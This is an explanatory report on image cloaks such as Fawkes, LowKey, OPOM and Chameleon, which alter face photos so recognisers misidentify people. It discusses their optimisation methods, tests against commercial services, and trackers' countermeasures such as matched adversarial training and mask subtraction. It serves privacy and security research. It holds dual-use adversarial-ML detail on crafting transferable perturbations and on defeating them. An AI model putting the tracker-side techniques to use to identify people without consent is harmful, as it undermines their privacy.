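# Image Cloaks Against Face Recognition: Whether They Survive Retraining and Adaptive Attackers, and What This Implies for Adversarial Defences

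## How face recognisers work and what a cloak changes

An image cloak is a small, computed change to a photograph of a face. People barely notice it, but a face recogniser that uses the photograph as a reference computes a misleading representation of the person's face, and so fails to recognise them in ordinary photographs later. Since about 2020, researchers have built cloaks for people who want to post pictures of themselves without helping strangers identify them. Two much-studied tools are *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) and *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021). In this report, the *user* is the person who cloaks their photographs before posting them, and the *tracker* is whoever collects photographs and builds a face recogniser from them without consent.

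Some trackers work at a very large scale. The UK's Upper Tribunal, in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), described a US company whose software crawls the public internet for faces, assigns each one a set of numbers, and stores the results in a searchable database of tens of billions of images. A user has no control over how such a system works, only over the photograph before they post it.

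### From photograph to embedding

*SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools against face recognition, divides a recogniser's operation into five stages: collecting face images, preparing them, training a feature extractor, building a database of known people, and matching new faces against it. The feature extractor is a neural network that turns a face photograph into a list of numbers. Training a good one takes millions of labelled faces, so many operators buy or license one instead. An operator can therefore add a person to the database without training anything on that person's photographs, which affects what "retraining" means.

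Before the extractor runs, a detector finds the face in the picture, and software locates five landmarks on it (typically the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). In a step called alignment, the software then rotates, scales and shifts the image until the landmarks fall on the fixed positions of a template, and crops away the rest. In a current system, a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values typically shrinks to an aligned face of 12,544 pixels, which the extractor reduces to 512 numbers (Da Hora, 2026, *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*).

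Alignment can damage a cloak because a cloak is a pattern of pixel changes, and alignment recalculates every pixel on a new grid. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) shifted the grid by half a pixel without changing the scale or crop. One standard method of computing perturbations lost up to 55.5 percentage points of its protection, while a method that relies on coarser patterns lost at most 3.5. They also read the released code of protection methods from 2021 to 2026. Among the methods published after 2021 whose evaluation they could read, none aligned the face before testing. Many published protection figures were therefore measured on inputs that a deployed recogniser would never receive. Designers can avoid most of the loss by including alignment when they compute the cloak, as LowKey's designers did.

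The extractor's output, the list of 512 numbers, is the *embedding*. The individual numbers have no agreed meaning, but training pushes the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and those of different people apart. Some systems measure the straight-line distance between two embeddings and others the angle between them (as "cosine similarity"), but both treat closeness as a sign that the photographs show the same person. Da Hora observes that this overall design has stayed stable while the parts have improved. Protective tools therefore still target the feature extractor. *AuraMask* (2026), a project to make protective changes look like ordinary aesthetic filters, does this and leaves detection and alignment alone.

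### Matching a new face

*Gallery photos* are stored photographs of people whose names are known. A *probe photo* is a new photograph whose subject the tracker wants to name, such as a frame from a security camera. Cherepanova and colleagues distinguish two tasks that are both called face recognition. Verification means checking whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone unlocks. Identification means finding out who a person is by comparing the probe with the whole gallery. Cloaks are mainly a defence against identification.

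The simplest way to identify someone is the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the gallery embedding closest to the probe's and returns the name attached to it. Alternatively, the tracker can add a classifier layer on top of the extractor and train it on the labelled gallery. The classifier divides the embedding space into one region per person and gives a probe the name of the region it falls in. When Cherepanova and colleagues tested two commercial services, Amazon's appeared to match faces without training on the uploaded photographs, whereas Microsoft's updated its model on them. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) treats nearest-neighbour matching as the more realistic picture of large-scale recognition, where the operator does not have an explicit list of everyone to be named.

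Most deployed systems also apply a threshold, and return no match when even the best candidate is not similar enough. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025), in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, illustrate this with a threshold of 4.0 on a scale where higher scores mean greater similarity. In one search the top candidate is Marcia at 4.498, and the system reports her. A search on another fragment of the same video wrongly ranks Mary first at 3.142, but that is below the threshold, so the system reports nobody. When a user's cloak works, the system may likewise return someone else's name or no name.

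Studies of cloaks often use two measures. *Rank-k accuracy* is the share of probe photos for which the right person appears among the k closest matches. Cherepanova and colleagues report it for k = 50 as well as k = 1, because police often work from a list of suspects. The *protection rate* is the share of a user's uncloaked probe photos that the recogniser fails to identify correctly. It usually counts only the top match, so it can be high even when the user's name is second on the list. The rate is above zero even without a cloak, because recognisers make mistakes about everybody. In one baseline test by Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, the error rate for people with no protection was 8%.

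### What a cloak changes

A cloak is a kind of adversarial example, which is an input that someone has changed slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Several research groups showed around 2013 that such changes exist for neural networks and that one can find them by optimisation. For a face the problem looks like this. Let x be the photograph, Φ(x) its embedding and δ the change to the pixels. The user's software looks for the δ that

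maximises distance(Φ(x), Φ(x + δ)), subject to size(δ) < ρ,

where ρ is a limit on how visible the change may be. The software can work out from the network's internals how a small change to each pixel would move the embedding. It nudges all the pixels in the useful direction, recalculates, and repeats. Shan and colleagues in practice steer the embedding towards the face of some dissimilar person instead of simply away from the user, but the purpose is the same: a small move in pixels and a large one in the embedding.

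This requires access to the extractor, and the user does not have access to the tracker's. They instead compute the cloak against a *surrogate model*, one they can inspect, and rely on *transfer*, the tendency of a perturbation computed on one model to fool another. Transfer does occur, but its success varies. The US standards institute NIST (2025) cites work tracing transfer to how vulnerable the target model is and how complex the surrogate is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Attacks for Good* that full access to the target, which research on attacks treats as the informative worst case for a model, is the easy case for someone protecting photographs. The harder test for that person is a recogniser they have never seen.

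A small example shows the effect on matching. Suppose that embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, so that each photograph were a point on a map. The tracker's gallery holds one photo of Alice and one of Bob. Without a cloak, Alice's photo would sit at (1, 0). She cloaked it before posting, and it sits at (8, 0). Bob's photo is at (2, 2). A camera then takes a new, uncloaked photo of Alice, which lands at (0.5, 0.5), close to where her real face belongs. The distances are:

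- to Alice's cloaked photo: √(7.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 7.5
- to Bob's photo: √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1

The recogniser returns "Bob" for the unaltered camera photo of Alice because his reference is nearer to it than her own misplaced one. This can happen even if Bob doesn't look much like Alice, and a larger gallery makes such a false match more likely. If the tracker accepted only matches closer than 1.5, the result would be "no match". If the tracker looked at the two closest names, Alice would be one of them, so the cloak would fail under rank-2 accuracy. If the gallery also held one uncloaked photo of her at (1, 0), the distance to it would be about 0.7 and the recogniser would return "Alice".

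Papers classify cloaks as either *poisoning*, which changes the data a model is built from, or *evasion*, which changes the input it is asked about. Cherepanova and colleagues call LowKey an evasion tool, while Radiya-Dixit and colleagues class it with Fawkes as poisoning. The user computes a cloak the same way as an evasion attack on the extractor, which supports the evasion label. But the cloaked photo goes into the gallery and the probe stays clean, so the cloak's place in the system makes it poisoning. Specifically, it is "clean-label" poisoning, because the name attached to the photo remains correct.

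Security researchers also use "attacker" and "defender" in a way that runs against most readers' sympathies. They call whoever tries to make a model fail the attacker, so the user is the attacker and the tracker, who wants the model to work, is the defender. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues adopt these terms but note that it is the trainer who "aims to breach the user's privacy". Zhang and colleagues reverse them, calling the owner of the image the protector and the operator of the unwanted system the adversary. Under either naming, a cloak protects a person by attacking a model, so the model's defence succeeds when the cloak fails.

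Cloaks differ from two other ways of hiding a face. The first is to wear a pattern that alters what the camera sees. NIST gives printed eyeglass frames as an early example, and *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) places optimised patterns on regions of the face. Worn patterns are a form of evasion. They work only while the person wears them, but they can help someone whose clean photographs are already in a gallery. The second way, face replacement, swaps the face in a picture for a blurred or synthetic one, so that human viewers can no longer recognise the person either. A cloak leaves the person recognisable to friends and doesn't require them to wear anything in public, but it can work only through photographs that the tracker already holds.

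### Three meanings of "retraining"

Whether cloaks survive retraining depends on what the tracker retrains and on what data. Shan and colleagues reported protection above 95% regardless of how the tracker trained its model. A year later, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that no cloaking strategy can protect users. The two papers disagree on substance, but part of the conflict arises because "retraining" can refer to three different procedures.

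**Ordinary training on cloaked photos.** The tracker, unaware of the cloak, collects Alice's cloaked pictures, labels them "Alice" and trains a classifier on them. In the example, the region for "Alice" forms around (8, 0), and the new photo at (0.5, 0.5) falls in Bob's. This training is how the cloak takes effect on a classifier. The claim by Shan and colleagues concerns this case, whether the tracker adds a layer to an existing extractor or trains a whole network from scratch. Training from scratch produces a new extractor, but in their tests it was of the same generation as the user's surrogate.

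**The tracker can switch to a newer feature extractor.** It keeps the old photographs and runs them through a better network, perhaps one that did not exist when Alice made her cloak. The tracker doesn't need to know about cloaks to do this, and the new network recomputes every photo's position on the map. Suppose the new extractor puts her cloaked photo at (1.5, 0.5) and leaves the other two points where they were. The distance from the new photo to her cloaked one is now 1, Bob is still 2.1 away, and the answer is "Alice". Only experiments can show whether cloaks transfer to later models or fail like this. Trackers do have a reason to upgrade. Hom and colleagues compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on footage from a concourse, with 48,000 people in the gallery, and the share of people missed fell from 35% to 5%.

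**Training on matched cloaked and uncloaked photos.** A tracker who can run the cloaking tool can cloak public photographs of other people and train the extractor to give both versions of each person's face similar embeddings. If this generalises to people outside the training set, Alice's cloaked photo moves back towards (1, 0), although the tracker has never had a clean picture of her. The procedure resembles adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples that are recomputed at every stage to exploit its current weaknesses. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress that the tracker's task is much easier, because Alice's cloak doesn't change after she posts the photo. They add that matched training could even happen by accident, because some users have both cloaked and uncloaked photographs online under the same name, and an extractor trained on these would learn to treat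 the two alike.

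## Fawkes and the case that cloaks protect

The main evidence that cloaks can withstand a tracker's training comes from Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago, who built Fawkes. They presented it at a security conference in August 2020, after the press had reported that Clearview held some 3 billion scraped photographs. They argued that existing tools did not meet this threat. Patterned glasses and hats are conspicuous, and their designers need full access to the recogniser, so a tracker can defeat them by updating its model. Clean-label poisoning made a model misread only one photograph chosen in advance, but a user needs it to misread every future photograph of them. Other researchers had tried to corrupt the training data so that the model performed badly, but this protected people only half the time, and the poor performance might alert the tracker.

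Fawkes is supposed to leave the tracker with a model that seems to work. If the tracker tests the model on other photographs from its scraped collection, the model identifies the user correctly, because those photographs are cloaked too. It fails only on uncloaked photographs of the user. ID Tech Wire quoted Ben Zhao, one of the professors behind the project, comparing the cloaked photo to "a Trojan Horse".

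The claims for Fawkes assume a tracker who has plenty of computing power, collects photographs from public web pages, has no access to private albums, and wants to recognise many people rather than one in particular. Wenger and colleagues note that most tools of this kind share the last assumption, because anyone looking for one specific person has easier methods than a large recognition system. Shan and colleagues concede that cloaking cannot withstand a tracker determined to recognise one individual and prepared to follow them in person.

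### Computing the cloak

Fawkes starts by choosing a *target*, a different person whose embeddings the user's photographs will imitate. The software draws candidates at random from a public collection of faces and averages each candidate's embeddings into a single point, the centroid. It then selects

T = argmaxₖ minₓ Dist(Φ(x), Cₖ),

where Φ is the feature extractor, x runs over the user's photographs and Cₖ is the centroid of candidate k. For each candidate, the software finds the user's photo that lies closest to that person. It then takes the candidate for whom even this closest photo is farthest away. In the paper's illustration, the user is Gwyneth Paltrow and the target is Patrick Dempsey.

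For each photo x, the software next picks a random photo x_T of the target and searches for the pixel change δ that solves

minimise Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)) + λ · max(|δ| − ρ, 0).

The first term is the distance between the embeddings of the cloaked photo and the target's photo, so reducing it pulls the user's embedding towards the target. The second term penalises visible changes. Here |δ| is the DSSIM (structural dissimilarity index), a measure of how different two images look to people, which is zero when they are identical. The budget ρ is 0.007 in most of the experiments. A change within the budget adds no penalty. A change of 0.009 adds a penalty of 0.002 times λ, and if λ is large, this is enough to push the search back towards the budget. The software repeats the adjustment 1,000 times for each photo.

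Shan and colleagues move the embedding towards that of a real face, although it would be simpler to push it as far as possible from the user's own in any direction. They do this because a specific target makes the search faster, and because an unrestricted push can produce extreme embeddings that a tracker could detect as anomalies. The software also computes a separate cloak for each photo, so the pixel patterns differ between photos and are harder to find and remove.

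The target does not have to be in the tracker's system. In the earlier two-number example, the recogniser errs because Bob is closer to Alice's new photo than her cloaked reference at (8, 0) is. This happens whether or not the gallery also contains the target, somewhere near (8, 0). But the gallery must contain someone who, like Bob, is closer to the new photo than the cloaked reference is. If the only other person were at (20, 0), the new photo would be 7.5 away from Alice's cloaked reference and 19.5 away from that person, and the recogniser would correctly answer "Alice".

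In the experiments, cloaks protected the user 68% of the time against recognisers that covered only two people, but over 99% of the time against those that covered more than six. The size of a database like Clearview's therefore helps the user.

Finally, the user has to keep uncloaked photographs from appearing under their name, for instance by removing their tag from friends' pictures. Fawkes depends on most of the tracker's photos of the user being cloaked, and the main experiments assume that all of them are.

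### Protection when the tracker's extractor is unknown

In laboratory tests, Shan and colleagues trained two network designs on each of two face datasets, WebFace (about 500,000 images) and VGGFace2 (about 3.1 million), which gave four feature extractors. The simulated tracker added a classifier layer to one of these extractors and trained it on photos of public figures. One of them played the user and had cloaked all their own training photos. Without cloaks, such classifiers correctly identified the person in 90–96% of test photos. When the user had computed the cloaks on the tracker's own extractor, a budget only slightly above 0.005 was enough to keep the classifier from ever recognising the user in an uncloaked photo.

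Cloaks worked less well when the user's and tracker's extractors differed. A cloak that moved the embedding almost to the target on the user's network moved it only slightly on the tracker's. To address this, the team adversarially trained the user's extractor before computing cloaks on it.

An ordinary extractor reacts strongly to some faint pixel patterns that matter little to other networks, and the search for a cloak can exploit these patterns to move the embedding with almost no visible change. Adversarial training makes the extractor less sensitive to them, so a cloak with the same budget has to change features that face networks more generally share. Those changes are more likely to affect the tracker's network too. Shan and colleagues took the idea from earlier research on transfer, which had found that perturbations computed on robust models fool other models more often. Adversarial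 training is normally used to defend a model, but in Fawkes the user applies it to the surrogate to attack the tracker's model more effectively.

The team tested every pairing of the four user extractors with the four tracker extractors on two sets of public figures, for 32 combinations. Cloaks from the adversarially trained extractors gave 100% protection in 27 of them and 95–99% in the other five. All five came from pairs that shared a training collection, a network design or both. Within this set of models, the user therefore did not need to guess what the tracker was using. The set is narrow, however, with only two designs and two collections, all available to the researchers at the same time.

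The Fawkes team also tested a tracker who trains a whole network from scratch. The user was one of the roughly 10,000 people in WebFace, and their cloaks were computed with an extractor adversarially trained on VGGFace2. The tracker trained a new network on all of WebFace, with the user's photographs cloaked. Protection was 100%, and stayed there when the team varied the user and the surrogate extractor. This is good evidence that training on cloaked photographs does not by itself undo a cloak, even when it produces a new extractor. However, the training data contained no clean photographs of the user, so the tracker had no reason to treat the user's cloaked and clean faces as the same person.

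### The test on commercial services

The team then tried Fawkes on three services whose internal workings they could not inspect. One of the co-authors supplied 82 photographs of themselves, taken in varied light and with different poses and expressions. The team uploaded 50 of these as the known photos and used the other 32, uncloaked, as probes. They repeated the test with no cloak, with cloaks from an ordinary extractor and with cloaks from an adversarially trained one. The protection rates were:

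| Service | No cloak | Cloak from ordinary extractor | Cloak from adversarially trained extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Azure trains on the uploaded photos, so it probably resembles the classifiers in the laboratory tests. Amazon matches photos directly. Shan and colleagues had not designed Fawkes for this, but they expected it to work because a cloaked and an uncloaked photo of the same person should get a low similarity score. Face++, a Chinese system that Alipay uses to authenticate payments, had a reputation for withstanding attacks. It recognised the co-author in every probe despite the ordinary cloaks.

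This is the most impressive result in the paper, because the services were outside the researchers' control and the adversarially trained extractor clearly made the difference. But it rests on one face, so it can't show how the protection rate varies between people. Even if the 32 probes counted as independent trials, 32 successes out of 32 would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 91%. The project's web page, preserved in a copy as Donestech's *Image "Cloaking" for Personal Privacy*, nonetheless described Fawkes as "100% effective against state-of-the-art facial recognition models". Cherepanova and colleagues later found it much weaker against Amazon's service.

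### The countermeasures that the team tried

Shan and colleagues also tried to defeat their own cloaks, assuming a tracker who knew exactly which extractor the user had used to compute them.

The simplest approach for a tracker is to process the scraped photographs to try to remove the cloak. Rotating, shifting and zooming the images left protection at 100%. Blurring left it above 98% while lowering the recogniser's accuracy on everyone else by up to 18%, and adding random noise was similarly unhelpful. JPEG compression reduced protection, but it reduced normal accuracy more. With each of these methods, a tracker would have to make its whole system less accurate to recognise the few people who use cloaks.

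A tracker might instead look for cloaked photos and discard them. Standard methods for detecting poisoned data search for outliers among a person's images, so they fail when every image of the person is cloaked. The team devised two better tests. One, for a tracker that also has photos of the target, looks for supposedly different people with suspiciously similar embeddings. The gap between the user and the target was three standard deviations smaller than the usual gap between people. The user can avoid detection by stopping the optimisation early, when a photo has covered 80% of the distance to the target. Protection stayed at 100% with this change.

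For the other test, the tracker needs some uncloaked photos of the user. The tracker splits each person's embeddings into two groups and measures the distance between them. For most people the groups lie close together, but cloak users have one group around the real face and another around the false one. Their separation was three standard deviations above average. Choosing a target at an average distance, instead of the farthest one available, brought the separation to within one standard deviation of normal, again without loss of protection. But in both cases the user has to anticipate the test before posting the photo.

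A more robust recogniser did work as a countermeasure. The team gave the user's extractor 3 rounds of adversarial training and the tracker's 20, and protection fell to 64%. They could restore it to 100% by raising the visibility budget above 0.01, but even the original budget of 0.007 can be too high for high-resolution photographs. Shan and colleagues had described changes of that size as barely detectable. *Oriole* (2021), a study of how to defeat Fawkes, reported the same for the small images in a standard research collection, but also applied the same settings to 54 photographs of more than 3 million pixels each. One cloaked portrait of a boy had wrinkles, shadows and irregular purple spots.

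Robustness tends to lower a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs, but Shan and colleagues tested Fawkes against a robust tracker because later work might reduce that loss. The tracker was trained on general adversarial examples. They did not test a tracker that runs Fawkes on other people's photographs and trains on the matched pairs of original and cloaked images. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used that method against Fawkes a year later.

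Capetowner's *This tool could protect your photos from facial recognition* (2020), a reprint of a New York Times article, reported that Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, had tried cloaked photos on the company's app and said they did not interfere with it. He also suggested that Clearview could use Fawkes to improve its own model. Zhao replied through UChicago CS, his department's news page, that this amounted to adversarial training, which he said does not work against poisoning: "Training his model on cloaked images will corrupt the model". He said this was because Clearview could not tell which of its scraped photos were cloaked.

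Zhao's argument is reasonable for scraped photographs, but it does not cover a tracker who downloads Fawkes, which is free, and cloaks a set of clean photographs to know which version is which. Ton-That's own trial also settles little, because Clearview already held older, uncloaked pictures of many people, and Fawkes works by displacing the stored references. Zhao expected each user's cloaked photos to outnumber the old ones over time. This could be enough to mislead a classifier, but under nearest-neighbour matching a single clean photo may still identify the user.

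The paper makes weaker claims about durability than the project's web page does. A later workaround could expose photographs that people cloaked and posted years before. Shan and colleagues write that they are "under no illusion that this proposed system is itself future-proof". They call the system a first step and hope later work will provide long-term protection.

### What the tool offers its users

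Fawkes's developers never argued that it had to be unbreakable to be worth using. Emily Wenger, who led the project with Shawn Shan, told UChicago CS that its purpose was to give individuals some power to fight back when they had none. Zhao argued that if cloaking became common, ideally as an option built into social media sites, companies would find it harder and more expensive to recognise people without their consent. Wenger did not expect regulation to make such tools unnecessary. She said in a 2021 UChicago CS notice that companies would exploit loopholes and that there would always be a gap between what the law accepts and what people want.

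The cost argument depends on many people routinely cloaking their photos, and the download figures are only weak evidence that they do. Fawkes had nearly 100,000 downloads by early August 2020, within weeks of its release. That rose to about 500,000 by April 2021 and more than 840,000 by May 2022. But *AuraMask* reports that few people regularly use such tools on the photos they share, partly because the visible changes keep them from looking the way they want to.

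Using Fawkes also takes some effort. According to its instructions, reproduced in OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, cloaking takes about 60 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. Users can choose a low, mid or high mode, and stronger protection requires a larger change to the image. When the instructions raise the question of how users can know that their images are secure, the team's only answer is that it is working on it. Users cannot query the tracker's recogniser, so they have no direct way to find out whether a cloak has worked.

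*AuraMask* gives some independent evidence of how much the modes matter. It measured how often three openly available recognisers still matched a cloaked photo to its unaltered original. From the low to the high mode, the match rate fell from 99% to 86% on ArcFace and from 89% to 52% on FaceNet, but it never dropped below 99% on VGGFace. This test is harder for a cloak than those in the Fawkes paper, because the tracker has the original of the cloaked photo and there is no Bob in the gallery to produce a false match. Even so, the results vary much more between recognisers than the 95–100% range in the original experiments would suggest.

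Fawkes has changed since those experiments. The first widely used version, 0.3, came out in July 2020, and the team soon adjusted it after the New York Times article described conspicuous distortions. In early 2021, Azure began to recognise people from photos that Fawkes had cloaked. According to BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* (2026), the researchers reported signs of adversarial training against their tool. Wenger was less definite in Behance's *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, a repost of an MIT Technology Review article: "We don't know what happened." Microsoft might have changed its algorithm for unrelated reasons, or its model might have seen so many Fawkes images that it learned to recognise the people in them. The second possibility would be a real case of the accidental matched training that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe.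 The team released an update that worked against Azure again, but it could only help with photos that users had not yet cloaked.

Version 1.0 followed in April 2021. According to the release notes in Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), it computes cloaks on newer ArcFace extractors and picks models at random to make the cloaks vary more. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that its cloaks transferred to other extractors much better than version 0.3's had, though not to the most recent ones they tried. Fawkes was still available for Windows, Mac and Linux in early 2026, but not for phones. BGR dates its last update to May 2022, so anyone who cloaks a photo with it today relies on surrogates at least four years old.

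## LowKey and later cloaks for photo-matching systems

Fawkes was designed mainly against a tracker who trains a classifier on the user's photos. Cherepanova and colleagues objected that high-performance recognisers seldom work this way. The operators of such recognisers take an existing extractor and identify new faces by comparing embeddings. LowKey, which the team released as a web tool, cloaks photos against these systems. Later designers kept its basic idea and tried to fix two drawbacks: the computing time each photo needs, and the tendency of a user's cloaked photos to match one another.

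### What LowKey optimises

For a photo x, the software searches for an altered version x′. Up to a scaling factor, it solves

maximise (1/2n) · Σᵢ [ ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(x′))‖² + ‖fᵢ(A(x)) − fᵢ(A(G(x′)))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x′).

Each fᵢ is one of n = 4 feature extractors. A is the recogniser's preprocessing step, which finds the face, aligns it and shrinks it to 112 by 112 pixels. G is a Gaussian blur.

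The first squared distance measures how far the cloaked photo's embedding is from the original's. Fawkes pulls the embedding towards somebody else's face, but LowKey has no target person and only pushes it away from the original. Because the formula includes A, the alignment and shrinking step, only changes that survive that step raise the score.

The second distance is the same gap for a blurred copy of the cloaked photo. Blurring removes fine-grained noise, so a cloak made only of such noise would score badly here, and the search has to find smoother changes. When the team blurred the photos before recognition, their eight test extractors correctly identified 13–23% of probes at rank 1 if the cloaks were made without the blur term, and at most 1% if they were made with it.

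The sum covers four extractors, made by training each of two network designs with two methods for faces, ArcFace and CosFace. Cloaks computed on a single extractor often transferred badly. In one pairing, rank-50 accuracy was 0.4% on the surrogate and 53.0% on a network of the other design. Cloaks computed on all four together kept rank-50 accuracy between 0.6% and 5.5% on all eight extractors tested, four of which were not in the ensemble. Fawkes had addressed the same problem by making a single surrogate more robust. All eight extractors were trained on the same collection of faces, so this experiment gives little evidence about recognisers trained on other data.

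The last term, LPIPS, estimates how different two pictures look to people by comparing the internal responses of a network trained on ordinary photographs. The weight α sets how heavily visible change is penalised. LowKey has no fixed limit like the budget in Fawkes, so the size of the change varies from photo to photo. The choice of α strongly affects protection. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 to make the cloaks less conspicuous increased Amazon Rekognition's rank-50 accuracy from 2.4% to 17.2%.

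The software finds x′ in 50 steps. At each step, it calculates how each pixel should change to raise the score, then moves the pixel slightly in that direction.

### The test on commercial services

Cherepanova and colleagues tested LowKey on FaceScrub, a collection of over 100,000 photos of 530 public figures, which comes with a million photos of other people as distractors. They kept a tenth of each person's photos as probes and put the rest in the gallery. They then chose 100 people at random and cloaked all their gallery photos, so that a small group of users was mixed in with a much larger population of non-users. For comparison, they repeated the test with Fawkes, using its developers' own code at the highest protection setting. The share of the users' probes that each service identified was:

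| Service and measure | No cloak | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, rank 1 | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, rank 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, rank 1 | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The Azure test left out the distractors, because that service needs a name for each photo it trains on.

The rank-50 result on Amazon is the strongest evidence for LowKey. Someone who checked the 50 closest matches by hand would still have missed the user in more than 97% of searches. The test also used 100 faces, whereas the commercial test of Fawkes used one.

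Protection was much weaker on full-size photographs. The team cloaked such photos for ten people at varying strengths. Rekognition found the right person among the top 50 for 94.5% of probes at the weakest setting and 32.5% at the strongest. Azure's rank-1 accuracy fell from 75.5% to zero over the same range. The team attributes the weaker protection to the services' unknown methods of detection, alignment and shrinking, which affect large images more, and advises users to cloak smaller images.

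Rekognition's accuracy also depended on the number of gallery photos. Its rank-50 accuracy was 32.5% when these ten people had an average of 17 photos each, but 11% when they had only five each. Under nearest-neighbour matching, each additional photo a user posts gives the tracker another chance to find one whose cloak worked badly. The team suggests that users change their profile pictures less often.

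All of these cloaks visibly change the photo. Cherepanova and colleagues acknowledge that LowKey alters skin texture and adds spots, while Fawkes tends to add moustaches or lines on the nose. They suspect that no cloak can fool a modern face recognition system without a visible change.

### Why Fawkes did so much worse than in its own tests

The Fawkes team had reported 100% protection on both services with cloaks from an adversarially trained extractor. Cherepanova and colleagues criticise the design of that test, including its gallery of only 50 photos and its reliance on the top match. These differences explain only part of the gap.

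Adding photos of other people to the gallery helps the user, so a million distractors should have made Fawkes look better, but adding photos of the user has the opposite effect in LowKey's results. FaceScrub averages about 190 photos per person before near-duplicates are removed, compared with the 50 known photos in the Fawkes test.

The matching task also differed, because the Fawkes team used the face-verification function on Amazon's service. A cloak defeats verification once the score drops below the acceptance threshold, but in a ranked search the same low score can still be the highest. Suppose a user's cloaked photo scores 40 out of 100 against a new photo of them. A service that accepts only scores above 80 will reject the match, but a ranked search will put the user first if nobody else in the gallery scores more than 30. This difference can't explain the result on Azure, however.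 Azure trains on the uploaded photos, which is the situation Fawkes was built for, and it still recognised 74.2% of probes.

Rank-50 accuracy is a harsher test than the rank-1 accuracy in the Fawkes paper, because a cloak must keep the right person out of the first 50 matches. On Amazon, Fawkes raised the rate of wrong top matches from 6.3% to 22.5%, but the right person was nearly always still among the first 50. The cloaks had moved the embeddings, but not far enough. Even the 22.5% rank-1 error rate contradicts the earlier claim of complete protection.

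The two teams may also have tested different cloaks. LowKey's paper dates from January 2021, before the release of Fawkes 1.0, whose cloaks transferred better. The comparison also does not control for how visibly each tool changes a photo. LowKey sets no fixed limit on its changes, so part of its advantage may come from making larger ones. Still, the LowKey test was the better guide for someone choosing a tool in early 2021, because it included 100 people and used a realistic search.

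### One mask for every photo

LowKey needed 32 seconds per full-size photo on the team's graphics processor, and Fawkes needed 54. That is slow for an album and impractical for video. People without suitable hardware would also have to send every original photo to a server. In *OPOM* ("one person one mask"), Zhong and Deng (2022) proposed computing a single pattern for each person, which the user can then add to any photo of themselves with almost no further computation.

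Such a mask has to work on photos that did not exist when the software computed it. Pushing each training photo's embedding away from its own original position is not enough, because it might land near another genuine photo of the same person. OPOM therefore treats the user's face as a region. It takes up to ten photos, computes their embeddings and forms their convex hull, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all. On a two-number map, this would be the shape that a rubber band makes when stretched around the points. The software then searches for the pixel pattern ΔX that maximises

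Σᵢ distance( f(Xᵢ + ΔX), H ),

where Xᵢ is the user's i-th photo, f is the surrogate extractor and H is the hull. The distance runs to whichever point of the hull is nearest. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Unlike Fawkes and LowKey, OPOM cloaks the probe, which researchers call evasion. Zhong and Deng assume that recognition services already have clean photos of the user, who wants to keep new posts from being linked to them.

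Zhong and Deng tested the masks on 500 ordinary people and 500 celebrities, using three surrogates and six target extractors. Each search compared a masked probe with one clean photo of the same person and at least 10,000 distractors. Protection rates ranged from 57% to 87% for the ordinary people and from 40% to 70% for the celebrities, depending on the surrogate and target. Masks often failed on photos with a turned head, unusual light or a partly covered face if the training photos included nothing similar. In their comparison, methods that make a separate cloak for each photo, including LowKey, still protected better. The same group's later *AdvCloak* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) trained a generative network to produce the masks, which cut the time to make one from 2.81 to 0.05 seconds.

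*Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) returns to protecting gallery photos, using a reusable mask. Its system, Chameleon, finds the face in a photo, resizes the user's mask to fit and subtracts it from the pixels. Chameleon computes the mask from small batches of the user's photos, adjusting a single pattern to move all their embeddings away from those of the originals. It adds a penalty when a masked photo's structural similarity to the original falls too far.

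The main novelty is the choice of surrogates. Cherepanova and colleagues had combined several networks, but Chow and colleagues selected networks that make different mistakes. For each candidate pair, they took the validation photos that one network got wrong and measured how often the other disagreed with it. They chose the most diverse pair from eight extractors. Masks from this pair gave an average protection rate of 96%, compared with 73% for the least diverse pair.

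The test used 123 probes of ten celebrities and a gallery of nearly 50,000 photos. Average protection against the six extractors outside the chosen pair was between 90.7% and 97.4%. Protection could be lower for individuals. One extractor identified Morena Baccarin in three of 11 probes. Each of the six extractors shared either its network design or its training dataset with a member of the pair, so this was a fairly easy test of transfer. In another experiment, with three surrogates, masks worked against FaceNet and MagFace, two recognisers built with other training methods.

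Applying a Chameleon mask takes 0.0076 seconds. A service the user trusts can later add the mask back to the photo and recognise the face again. For Baccarin, this raised accuracy from 7% to 100%, while adding another person's mask did not help.

Reusing one mask across a user's photos makes the mask easier to remove. If a tracker obtains one photo in both its original and cloaked forms, the difference between them is approximately the mask, which the tracker could then remove from the user's other photos. Fawkes avoids this risk because it computes a separate cloak for each photo.

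### When cloaked photos match each other

The usual test of a cloak compares cloaked photos with clean ones. A tracker can also search with a cloaked photo, such as a profile picture from one website, to find other photos of the same person. In the two-number example, Alice's cloaked reference is at (8, 0), far from her real face. If another of her cloaked photos is at (8.2, 0.1), the distance between the two is about 0.2, so the search matches them even though neither reveals much about her real face.

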